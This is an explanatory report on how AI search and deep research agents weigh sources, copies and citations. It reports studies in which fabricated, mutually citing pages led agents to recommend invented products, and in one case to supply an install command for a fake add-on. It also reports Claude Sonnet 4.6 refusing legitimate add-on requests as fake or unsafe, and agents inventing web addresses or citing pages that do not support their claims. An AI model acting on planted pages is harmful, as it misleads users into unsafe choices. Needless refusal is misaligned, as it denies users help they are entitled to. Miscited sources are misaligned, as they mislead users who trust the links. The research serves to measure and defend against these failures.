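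The opposing view is that a site's name is evidence about things the agent can't check. A snippet rarely shows whether a shop honours refunds, whether a hotel's photos are genuine or whether a paper's data are sound. Shops, booking sites and journals differ in how well they guard against such problems, so an agent that ignores the name discards this evidence.

The two views can be reconciled by asking what the name adds to the text. Let $H$ be a quality the user wants, $x$ the text the agent has read and $s$ the site. The name adds nothing if

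$$P(H \mid x, s) = P(H \mid x)$$

Suppose a user wants a 30-watt USB charger for under €15. A famous retailer lists a 20-watt one for €12, while Temu, a low-cost online marketplace, has a listing for a 30-watt one at €11. The retailer's reputation doesn't change its charger's wattage, so on this requirement the agent should go by the item.

Now suppose that both listings say 30 watts. The user presumably also wants a charger that doesn't overheat, but a seller is unlikely to admit that its charger does, so the site's record is useful. The Brussels Times, in *Serious safety risks warns Belgian consumer watchdog over Temu and Shein*, reported on tests of 54 USB chargers from Temu and a similar marketplace, Shein. Only two passed every test, and several others heated to more than 100°C in use. Across all the product types tested, almost two thirds of the items from Temu and 73% of those from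 Shein failed at least one requirement, according to Euroconsumers' *Systemic failures in product compliance on Temu and Shein*.

To compare the two sites, the agent also needs the retailer's pass rate. Suppose it is 80%, compared with 2 out of 54, or about 4%, for the marketplace. An agent that uses the sites' records would take each site's pass rate as the chance that its charger passes. An agent that ignores the site would have to give both chargers the same chance, such as the average of 42%, and might then choose the marketplace's because it is a euro cheaper.

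The site's record can matter much less when the agent has better evidence about the item, such as an independent laboratory's test report on that exact model. The marketplace's overall pass rate still adds a little, because a marketplace with poor controls may sell a counterfeit of the tested model. A dishonest seller could also exaggerate the wattage, so the site can help the agent judge both what the listing claims and what it leaves out.

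By this standard, choosing Walmart because of its "typical" prices is a poor substitute for looking up the price. The agents in the experiment couldn't open the page, but most search agents can. Whether a charger overheats is different, since even the full page may not reveal it. Khan and colleagues don't say whether the preferences they found are desirable. The matched comparisons by Song and colleagues can't settle this either, because two items that meet the same stated requirements may still differ in safety or authenticity.

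OpenAI designed its shopping tools to take the source into account. *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a small version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to "read trusted sites, cite reliable sources", but doesn't explain how the company decides which sites to trust. *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* says that ChatGPT ranks sellers by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether they are the maker or primary seller of the product. Favouring the maker is a sensible way to avoid counterfeits, and it helps small manufacturers as much as famous ones. But ChatGPT chooses products based partly on text that the model generates before it considers any new search results, so a preference from training could affect the choice.

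## Copied pages and manufactured agreement

A search on how long leftover rice keeps might return one official page that gives a limit of one day and ten other pages that give four. However strong the agreement among those ten looks, they are only one piece of evidence if nine of them took the figure from the tenth. In that case only one writer had a reason for the figure, and if that writer was wrong, all ten pages are wrong.

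### Counting pages and weighing them

In a smaller case, an official statement gives a figure of one day and three forum posts give four days. Suppose that such official statements are right 90% of the time and forum posts 60% of the time, that one of the two figures must be right, and that the agent starts with equal odds on each.

A head count favours the forum by three to one. A better method weighs each source by its reliability. A source that is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to give a figure if it is true as if it is false (0.9/0.1 = 9), so the official statement multiplies the odds of "one day" by 9. Each forum post multiplies the odds of "four days" by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If three people wrote their posts independently, the odds in favour of the official figure are

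$$\frac{9}{1.5 \times 1.5 \times 1.5} = \frac{9}{3.375} \approx 2.67$$

which is a probability of 2.67/3.67, or 73%. If two of the posters copied the third, only one post counts. The odds are then 9/1.5 = 6, and the probability is 6/7, or 86%.

The gap widens with more posts. Ten independent posts would lower the probability that the official figure is right to about 14%, while ten copies of one post would leave it at 86%. An agent that can't distinguish copies from independent reports therefore can't tell whether the official figure is more likely right or wrong.

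Many real cases fall in between. Someone may repost the four-day figure partly because it matches their own experience, which adds a little evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a formula by Wu in which each of $m$ related sources counts as only a fraction of a source:

$$\kappa_m = \frac{1}{1 + \rho(m-1)}$$

Here $\rho$ is 0 for independent sources and 1 for pure copies. With three posts and $\rho = 0.5$, each post counts as half a post, and the probability of the official figure is 83%. But an agent would have to guess $\rho$.

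*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. It counts two claims as independent only if the agent can trace both to recognised original sources and the claims share none of those sources. Under this rule, a page of unknown origin can't confirm anything, which would exclude much of the web.

Agents that divide the work can also mistake each other's agreement for independent confirmation, because several of them may reach one conclusion after reading the same page. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested agents that shared a single feed. The systems accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they took a majority vote or had a judge review the agents' reports with access to the original material.

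### How much of the news is copied

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for nearly identical text and linked 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many matching articles. Most groups of copies involved two outlets, but 165 involved 11 or more.

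They also sorted 150 of the linked pairs by cause, with an AI assistant drafting the labels. In 52 pairs, both outlets carried the same news agency story. Another 40 pairs came from newspapers with a common owner, 22 from syndication and 8 from press releases. Most of the rest were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages.

Newspapers pay to reprint news agency stories, so the copying isn't dishonest. But each copy has its own web address, and the snippet may leave out the line crediting the agency.

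### When repetition outweighs the source

In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, models ranked government agencies above social media users. The researchers also tested whether repetition could overturn that ranking. They set one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference (points) |
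|---|---|
| In two tables, from two different users | 33.9 |
| In two tables, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| In one table that named both users | 6.2 |

All 13 models came to prefer the claim to the agency's when it appeared in two tables, but they still preferred the agency's when the claim appeared once with two names. Adding a second user made little difference unless the text also appeared twice, so the models seem to have responded mainly to the repetition.

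Schuster and colleagues then added an instruction that included the sentence "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training worked better than the instruction.

A search tool can produce a similar effect by splitting a page into several records. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested four small open models on the same 160 words, presented either as one search record or as four. Splitting one source's text into four records raised the relative probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered the relative probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points. If a tool returns four passages from the recipe blog and one from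 the agency, the blog may gain influence even though nobody has copied it.

### SearchGEO

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a setting closer to real search. Its test, SearchGEO, mixes fabricated pages promoting an invented product or service into real Google results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers ran each of 13 models on 308 cases, 44 with clean results and 264 with fabricated pages mixed in. They counted a fabricated page as successful if the agent recommended the invented product or service, even with a warning to consult a professional.

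The success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. When the search results contained no fabricated pages, no model recommended the made-up products. The test guaranteed that the agent's first search returned the fabricated pages, so these figures don't show how often agents mislead people in everyday use.

Pages were more persuasive when they agreed with one another. Averaged over the models, a single page that posed as an authority succeeded 14% of the time, three pages of different kinds that agreed succeeded 25% of the time, and three that cited one another succeeded 37% of the time. A review that cites a study, and a forum thread that cites both, add little evidence beyond the study itself, yet this arrangement worked at least as well on most models as three apparently separate pages. But the chain also included an authoritative-looking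 page, which may explain part of its success.

Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of apparently distinct sources. The pages succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made almost no difference, and neither did the pages' position in the search results.

Counting only recommendations understates the pages' influence. When the pages that cited one another did not lead to a recommendation, they still moved the answer noticeably towards their claim in 15% of cases.

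The two most resistant models seem to have resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged some pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched little, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied more on what it had learned in training.

### Why the two studies differ on repetition

Repeating one source changed the preferences of every model that Schuster and colleagues tested but had almost no effect in SearchGEO, which used a different setup. Schuster and colleagues gave models only three tables to read and measured probabilities in a forced choice. In SearchGEO, the agent saw up to ten results, most of them genuine, and answered freely. The main measure recorded only whether it recommended the product. SearchGEO's repetition test, run by Chen and colleagues, also covered just one model, which was not among those Schuster and colleagues tested.

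An experiment by Metales and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
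| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Repeating one outlet's report made phi4 much more likely to accept the claim, similar to what Schuster and colleagues found in their experiment. Repetition had no such effect on Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which matches the finding in SearchGEO. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so its results are little help in judging the effect of repetition.

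Differences between models can't be the whole explanation. Schuster and colleagues also tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and in their experiment it did respond to a repeated claim from a single user. The task probably matters too. A model choosing between two claims must favour one, while a model judging a single claim can reject it however often it appears.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro also complicate SearchGEO's conclusion that distinct sources drive success. Those sources differed in wording as well as name. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not accept three identical reports from three outlets significantly more often than one report, but it accepted three differently worded reports every time. Varied wording may therefore explain part of SearchGEO's effect. A model like this would discount reprints of the four-day figure but could still mistake three paraphrases of it for separate findings.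 *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also found that paraphrases of the same evidence could influence answers, although larger models tended to be more stable.

### Tracing reports to a common origin

Some models discount copied reports well when the prompt states where each report came from. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested this in invented scenarios with conflicting reports. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2.0 percentage points, and having a second person pass it on changed them by 5.7 points. Giving the second person a separate observation changed them by 58.7 points. A separate observation also changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. In another arrangement of the evidence, however, making the reports independent changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points, so the skill may not carry over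 between situations.

A model can also overreact to this information. When Metales and colleagues added a note that the three copies were reprints of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. Three reprints deserve as much trust as one report, and the model had accepted 64% of the false claims when given one report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story. The note had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4.

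Search results carry no such note, so a harness would have to find the copies itself. Metales and colleagues compared the wording of articles, which identified 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that language models had reworded. A second method, which checks whether an article adds any new names, dates or figures, caught 81% to 91% of the reworded articles, depending on which model had reworded them. But it caught only 17% of pairs in which journalists had written their own versions of a shared source, since journalists usually add details.

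In a test with claims inserted into real news articles, phi4 accepted 67% of the false claims when it saw every reworded copy and 14% when it saw only one report from each detected group of copies. Removing the copies also lowered its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. It did not help when two sources had agreed on the same falsehood without copying each other.

Comparing texts cannot always show whether pages share an origin. Liu and colleagues prove that a program can always recover shared origins from text alone only if identical text always has the same history, which isn't true on the web. Two pages that give the same limit for rice may rest on two laboratory studies or on one, and their wording may be the same either way.

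### Cautious instructions and false rejections

A developer can instead tell the agent to be careful. Chen and colleagues wrote an instruction based on guidance from the software security organisation OWASP. It told agents to rank sources by quality, require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat web content as possibly hostile. The table shows how often the misleading pages succeeded with and without the instruction.

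| Model | All misleading cases, without | All misleading cases, with | Three agreeing pages, without | Three agreeing pages, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 72.7% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 34.1% | 13.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 29.5% | 6.8% |

The instruction helped all three models, but Gemini 3 Flash still recommended the made-up product in more than half of the cases with three agreeing pages. Asking for several independent sources is sensible, but fabricated pages can look independent.

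Switching the harness to OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, lowered the overall success rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 but raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate for a single authoritative-looking page rose from 27.3% to 59.1% on Gemini 3 Flash.

Caution can also lead an agent to reject legitimate sources. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw in ten high-stakes situations. Even with clean search results, Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When the researchers added three fabricated pages, Claude always rejected the made-up add-on, while GPT-5.4-mini always accepted it and supplied the command to install it.

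A 0% success rate for misleading pages doesn't prove that an agent has good judgement, because an agent that refused every unfamiliar product would produce the same result. Claude's false rejections seem to have been limited to certain conditions, however. They disappeared in four versions of the task that only involved reading information, and Claude made none in small tests with another agent program and with ordinary developer tools.

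### One misleading document in a long report

Deep research systems read more pages than an ordinary search agent, so they have more chances to find a contradiction. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects them. Their program, MisKnow-Agent, generated a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, along with documents to support it. They added these documents to the material available to two open systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models. They counted a system as misled only if its report adopted the false conclusion as its own.

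| Misleading documents | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 60.3% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

The control shows that the systems didn't reach these conclusions by themselves. One document was enough to mislead the systems in more than half of the reports. Adding more had little further effect, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three. In SearchGEO, by contrast, the number of sources had a large effect on Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini Deep Research, which Zhu and colleagues tested separately, behaved more like Gemini 3 Flash. Its rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then levelled off.

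The tasks may explain some of this difference. SearchGEO's agents could recommend well-known products instead of the made-up one, while the search results may offer no obvious alternative to a false research conclusion. Whatever the reason, removing duplicates would do little to help a system that accepts the claims in the first document it reads.

Timing made the largest difference. When the document arrived before the research began, 40.5% of reports adopted its conclusion, compared with 85.5% when it arrived just before the system wrote the report. Searching after the document arrived evidently gave the systems some chance to replace or contradict its false claim.

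Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search tools all judged misleading. Those five included the three models that ran DeerFlow and WebThinker. These three could therefore recognise the documents as false when asked, but they often didn't check claims while writing a report.

Prompting agents to check evidence helped only partly. Without any defence, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports, depending on the model. An instruction to verify evidence lowered the range to 37–57%, and having a second agent check the finished report lowered it to 20–58%. Using both worked best for two models, but the third still adopted the false conclusion in 62% of reports, more than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same mixture of true and false documents, so it could find the misleading ones again and accept them.

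### What misleading pages have in common

The most effective pages in these studies contained no commands to the agent. In SearchGEO, hidden instructions succeeded in only 0.3% of cases, while pages that offered apparent evidence succeeded far more often.

Pages that looked like research also tended to be more successful. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, documents styled as academic papers misled 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. The prestige of the supposed institution mattered somewhat less. Documents attributed to the most prestigious institutions misled 61.0% of reports, compared with 46.2% for the least prestigious. Prestige had a larger effect on Gemini Deep Research, which adopted only 8% of the conclusions attributed to the least prestigious institutions.

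Misleading pages also often state an answer directly. In *DRNOISE*, the added false page stated its answer outright, while agents had to piece together the true answer from records such as delivery logs and certificates. Adding the false page lowered the accuracy of four capable models by 66 to 88 percentage points, with GPT-5.4 falling from 81.7% to 15.7%. The agents often retrieved some of the true records but still gave the false page's answer.

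Good pages have these features too. A food agency's page on rice answers directly in an official style, and other sites agree with it. An agent that distrusted every such page would lose some of its best sources. To check whether the agreement is real, the agent has to look beyond the pages, for instance by opening the study they cite or confirming that the institution exists.

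## Citing sources and checking the citations

Once an agent has settled on an answer, it has to show the user where its claims came from, usually with links after its sentences. Most users see no other part of the search, and the links help only if the linked pages support the claims.

### How a link gets into an answer

The safest method is for the model to cite a page by a label and the harness to fill in the stored address. WebGPT did roughly this, taking references only from pages it had opened, so it could quote a bad site but couldn't invent one. Anthropic offers developers a feature that points to the exact characters in a source document, as Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) note in *Cited but Not Verified*.

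A model can also write a web address in its answer as ordinary text. The page may not exist, because the model can get a real address wrong or generate a plausible but false one.

Even a correct link may not show how the agent reached its claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites work by Wallat and colleagues on models that write a claim from memory and then attach a page that happens to match. Up to 57% of the citations in that work were of this kind. Users can still check these claims against the attached pages.

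In the donated conversations, Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek cited between 3.5 and 4.9 pages per answer on average, while Grok cited only 0.7. Grok cited 5.7 through the developers' interface, so the low figure may come from the app's harness or from the way Grok exports its data.

### Checking one answer by hand

A citation can fail in four ways: the address doesn't exist, the page doesn't support the claim, the page supports it but is a poor source, or the answer doesn't name the page that supplied the claim. Checking in that order works best, because a page has to exist before anyone can judge whether it supports the claim.

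1. **Open the address.** If it doesn't load, look for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A copy proves that the page once existed. Without one, the model may have invented the address.
2. **Find the claim on the page.** Compare numbers, dates and qualifications, not just the topic.
3. **Judge the source.** Find out who published the page, whether they are in a position to know, and whether the text first appeared elsewhere.
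4. **Look for the page that supplied the claim.** If a claim has no citation, or its citation has failed, search the agent's result lists for a page that contains it. If there is none, the claim probably came from the model's memory.

Suppose an agent answers the rice question with five claims and four links.

| Claim | Link | Loads? | Supports the claim? | Good source? | Result of step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
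| 1. The food agency's limit for rice in the fridge is one day | The agency's rice page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| 2. *Bacillus cereus* can survive cooking | Another address on the agency's site | No, and no archived copy | – | – | A university page in the results contains it |
| 3. Reheating destroys the toxin | The same university page | Yes | No, the page gives the opposite | – | No result contains it |
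| 4. Rice cooked with vinegar keeps for four days | A recipe blog | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed |
| 5. Rice should go in the fridge within an hour | None | – | – | – | A health service page in the results contains it |

Three of the four links load (75%), two lead to a page that supports the claim (50%), and one of those pages is also a good source (25%). Only one claim in five passes every check (20%). A tester could truthfully report any of these scores for this answer, which is one reason published error rates vary so much.

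The failures also differ in how much harm they do. Claim 2 is true, although its link is dead. Claim 3 links to a university website, but it is false and could make someone ill.

### Addresses that don't exist

Rao and colleagues tested the addresses in research reports by ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted an address as invented if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine had no copy:

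$$\text{invented} = \text{not loading} - \text{not loading but archived}$$

Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 18.5% of addresses didn't load, and between 3.0% and 13.3% counted as invented. The rate of invented addresses was 10.7% for deep research systems and 4.8% for models with ordinary search. That gap comes from Gemini's deep research system, which had a rate of 13.3% and supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research addresses. OpenAI's deep research system had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the rate for most models with ordinary search.

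When four OpenAI search models cited addresses that failed to load, none of those addresses had an archived copy. This suggests that the models made up the addresses, because an outdated search index would have returned some real pages that have since disappeared.

The rates were much lower in everyday use. Amani and colleagues classed 1% to 2% of the citations from ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek as invented, and 0.3% of Grok's. They cited Rao and colleagues' method but applied it differently.

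| | Rao and colleagues | Amani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Benchmark research reports | Donated everyday conversations |
| Addresses per answer | 3 to 113 | 0.7 to 4.9 |
| Addresses counted | Every address in the report's text | Recorded citations, at least 94% of them from search results |
| Errors that could count as invented | Most server errors and failed connections | Only a reply that the page is missing or gone |

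The wider definition of an error probably explains only a small part of the gap. Amani and colleagues set aside the 8% to 10% of addresses that they couldn't check. In a related test, Rao and colleagues opened 600 unverified addresses in a real browser, and only 11% were dead. At that rate, counting the dead addresses among those set aside would add about one percentage point to Amani and colleagues' figures.

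The kind of answer probably matters more. An agent writing a long report has many more chances to supply a web address, while the everyday citations came almost entirely from the search tool. The benchmark models were also fairly old, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Pressure to cite may also contribute. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, by Davis and Mahmoud, found that stricter demands for citations were associated with more invalid references, while models without such demands made unsupported claims more often.

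Some of the "invented" addresses must be real, because the model can't have invented an address that its search tool gave it. In ChatGPT's conversations, 2.0% of the citations that the tool returned were classed as invented, compared with 1.0% of those the model supplied from memory. The pages the tool returned in this class more likely disappeared before the archive saved them, and the benchmark figures may include such pages too.

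A dead link can also point to an excellent source. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cited the official US climate assessment at a government web address that had shut down months earlier.

Dead links are the easiest citation failure to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and let them correct their answers. The share of addresses that didn't load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged. The tool checks only whether a page exists, so an agent could pass by replacing a dead link with any page that loads.

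### Pages that don't support the claim

Leading models now commonly provide working links, but their citations are often inaccurate. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models research questions and split the resulting reports into pairs of a claim and a cited page. They tested whether each link worked, then used a language model to judge whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

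| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who clicks a link and skims the page would probably be satisfied, because the page covers the subject. They would notice the errors only if they looked for the specific figure or date.

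The scoring was strict, however. A link at the end of a passage counted as the citation for every earlier sentence without its own link. If a five-sentence paragraph had only a link at the end, and that link supported only the last sentence, the paragraph scored one success and four failures, even if the writer meant the link for that sentence alone. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures.

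Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links kept working and pages stayed relevant at every depth. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts from different pages as they read more of them. The scoring rule may also explain part of the fall, because longer reports could have more sentences without their own link. If Onweller and colleagues are right, an agent that searches widely is more likely to find the food agency's page but also more likely to credit the agency with the blog's advice.

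### DeepTRACE's eight measures

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a fuller audit from failures that users had noticed in an earlier study. They put 303 questions to nine public search and deep research systems. 168 were debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

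The audit splits each answer into statements and builds two tables of ones and zeros. The citation matrix $C$ records which sources each statement cites, and the support matrix $S$ records which sources actually support it. For the rice answer, with a row for each claim and columns for the agency, the university and the blog, they are:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

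The dead link has no column because DeepTRACE leaves out pages it can't read. Citation accuracy divides the number of ones that the two matrices share by the number in $C$, and citation thoroughness divides it by the number in $S$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum C \odot S}{\sum C} = \frac{2}{3} \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C \odot S}{\sum S} = \frac{2}{3}$$

| Measure | What it records | Rice answer |
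|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Whether an answer to a debate question leaves out one side | Not a debate question |
| Overconfident answer | Whether a one-sided answer also sounds as confident as possible | Not a debate question |
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that help answer the question | 5/5 |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites | 0/4 |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 2/5 |
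| Source necessity | Share of sources needed to cover all the supported statements | 3/3 |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations that lead to a supporting page | 2/3 |
| Citation thoroughness | Share of the possible correct citations that the answer includes | 2/3 |

Claim 2 counts as supported because the university page contains it, even though the claim's own link is dead. The measures give the blog the same weight as the agency because $S$ records only whether a page supports a statement.

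Narayanan Venkit and colleagues ran the audit in August 2025. These are the results for the five deep research modes.

| System | One-sided debate answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% (40.3% in the paper's text) |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

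Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations. If 58% of the citations were accurate, three or four statements per report should have had support, yet the audit found support for almost none of the relevant statements. The judge model's decisions about support also correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62). The table is better evidence of wide differences between the systems than of any one system's exact rate.

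The debate results show that an answer can cite a supporting page for every statement and still leave out all the pages on the other side. Checking the links can't detect this omission. The wording of the questions encourages it, because someone who asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels has asked for one side's reasons. But GPT-5 also gave opposite one-sided answers when the researchers reversed the wording of a question, and a user who sees only one of those answers has no sign that the other sources exist.

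### Real pages that are poor sources

Agents tend to cite the better-known sites among their results. Amani and colleagues compared the sites using Tranco, a ranking of web domains by popularity, and found that cited pages came from higher-ranked sites than the results as a whole. The pages ChatGPT cited from memory came from even higher-ranked sites, and most of them were on Wikipedia.

Amani and colleagues call the higher-ranked sites more authoritative, but a popularity rank doesn't measure reliability. Reddit and YouTube, for example, rank far above most national food agencies, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found 22 very popular news sites with low reliability scores for their experiment. Amani and colleagues' finding fits the evidence that models favour famous names, but it doesn't show that they pick trustworthy pages.

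Seo and colleagues came closer to measuring whether a source suits the question. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance, and sent each one to ten models from five companies. After collecting the cited pages, they had 761,495 citations to score. A language model classified each citation, and a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as a failure.

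| What the score covers | Failures |
|---|---|
| Whether the sentence reflects what the page contains | 30.6% |
| Whether this type of source suits the subject | 27.1% |
| Whether the page's purpose fits the question | 5.1% |

The method is designed to fail a promotional page cited for a factual question. It judges suitability by both the subject and the type of source, so a personal blog may be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. The rice question could be classed as either, which would determine whether the recipe blog passes. The method also can't tell a careful newspaper from a careless one, because both are the same type of source.

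The three failures were close to independent. If they were fully so, the share of citations with all three would be

$$0.306 \times 0.271 \times 0.051 \approx 0.42\%$$

which is the share that Seo and colleagues observed. A tool that checks only whether pages support claims would therefore miss most of the unsuitable sources.

No model did best on both support and suitability. GPT-5 used an unsuitable type of source in 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the page in 42.3%. Claude Haiku misrepresented the page in 12.3% but used an unsuitable type in 30.1%, and nearly a third of its citations went to blogs and social media. Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but the test covered only five companies, so the pattern could instead reflect how a few products work. The data don't show that a model must give up one quality to gain the other.

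Differences between companies accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in the scores. Seo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the companies' search systems, but companies also train their models and write their harnesses differently, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of search. Comparing two Perplexity models is more informative. The reasoning version misrepresented its pages about half as often as the ordinary one (18.0% against 34.1%), but the share of unsuitable sources barely changed. More reasoning seems to have helped the model use its pages accurately, but not choose better ones.

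Small error rates add up over a long answer. Claude Sonnet misrepresented 13.1% of its sources and averaged 12.7 citations per answer. If the errors were independent, the share of answers with at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.131)^{12.7} \approx 83\%$$

The actual share was 62.9%, probably because errors cluster in some answers and answers vary in length. Counting all three types of failure, 71% to 96% of answers had at least one flawed citation, depending on the model.

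Readers may not be able to tell from an answer whether its sources are reliable or accurately represented. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, but their citations differed. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs and misrepresented them in 80% to 100% of cases.

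### Claims from pages the answer doesn't name

To find the sources behind an answer, Amani and colleagues split it into claims and compared each one with the cited pages, then with the pages the search returned but the answer didn't cite. The link next to a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. Other links in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims.

On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages the answer didn't cite. To the user, such a claim looks made up, although a page in the log would confirm it. The publisher gets no credit, and the user can't tell whether the claim came from the health service or a forum.

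A claim in an answer may come from the model's training even if an uncited page also contains it. An experimenter could test this by removing the page and seeing whether the claim disappears from the answer.

At least 15% of claims had no support in any page the agent had received. These claims also scored lower for factuality than claims that the adjacent link supported. The average scores out of 5 were 2.84 against 3.47 on ChatGPT, 3.40 against 4.40 on Grok, and 3.92 against 4.17 on DeepSeek. Unsupported claims are therefore worth checking, but they may still be true.

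A different small model on each platform judged whether the cited sources supported the claims, so that donated conversations would not pass between companies. Using different models makes comparisons between the platforms less reliable. The models agreed with human labels 93% of the time on a set of 30 examples.

### News citations since 2025

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports an early test of whether AI search tools could name their sources. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten news articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

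The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages.

Some tools cited a copy instead of the original. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT still cited one of its articles through a reprint on Yahoo News. Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, yet its paid version cited reprints for three of the ten *Tribune* articles. Because a reprint still supports the claim, a checker will find this error only by looking for where the text first appeared.

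Few people ask a chatbot to identify a paragraph, and the researchers ran each query once. Asking for an address may also have led tools to guess when they hadn't found the article. That could help explain why Grok's record looks much better in the donated conversations, where Amani and colleagues classed only 5 of its 1,950 citations as invented.

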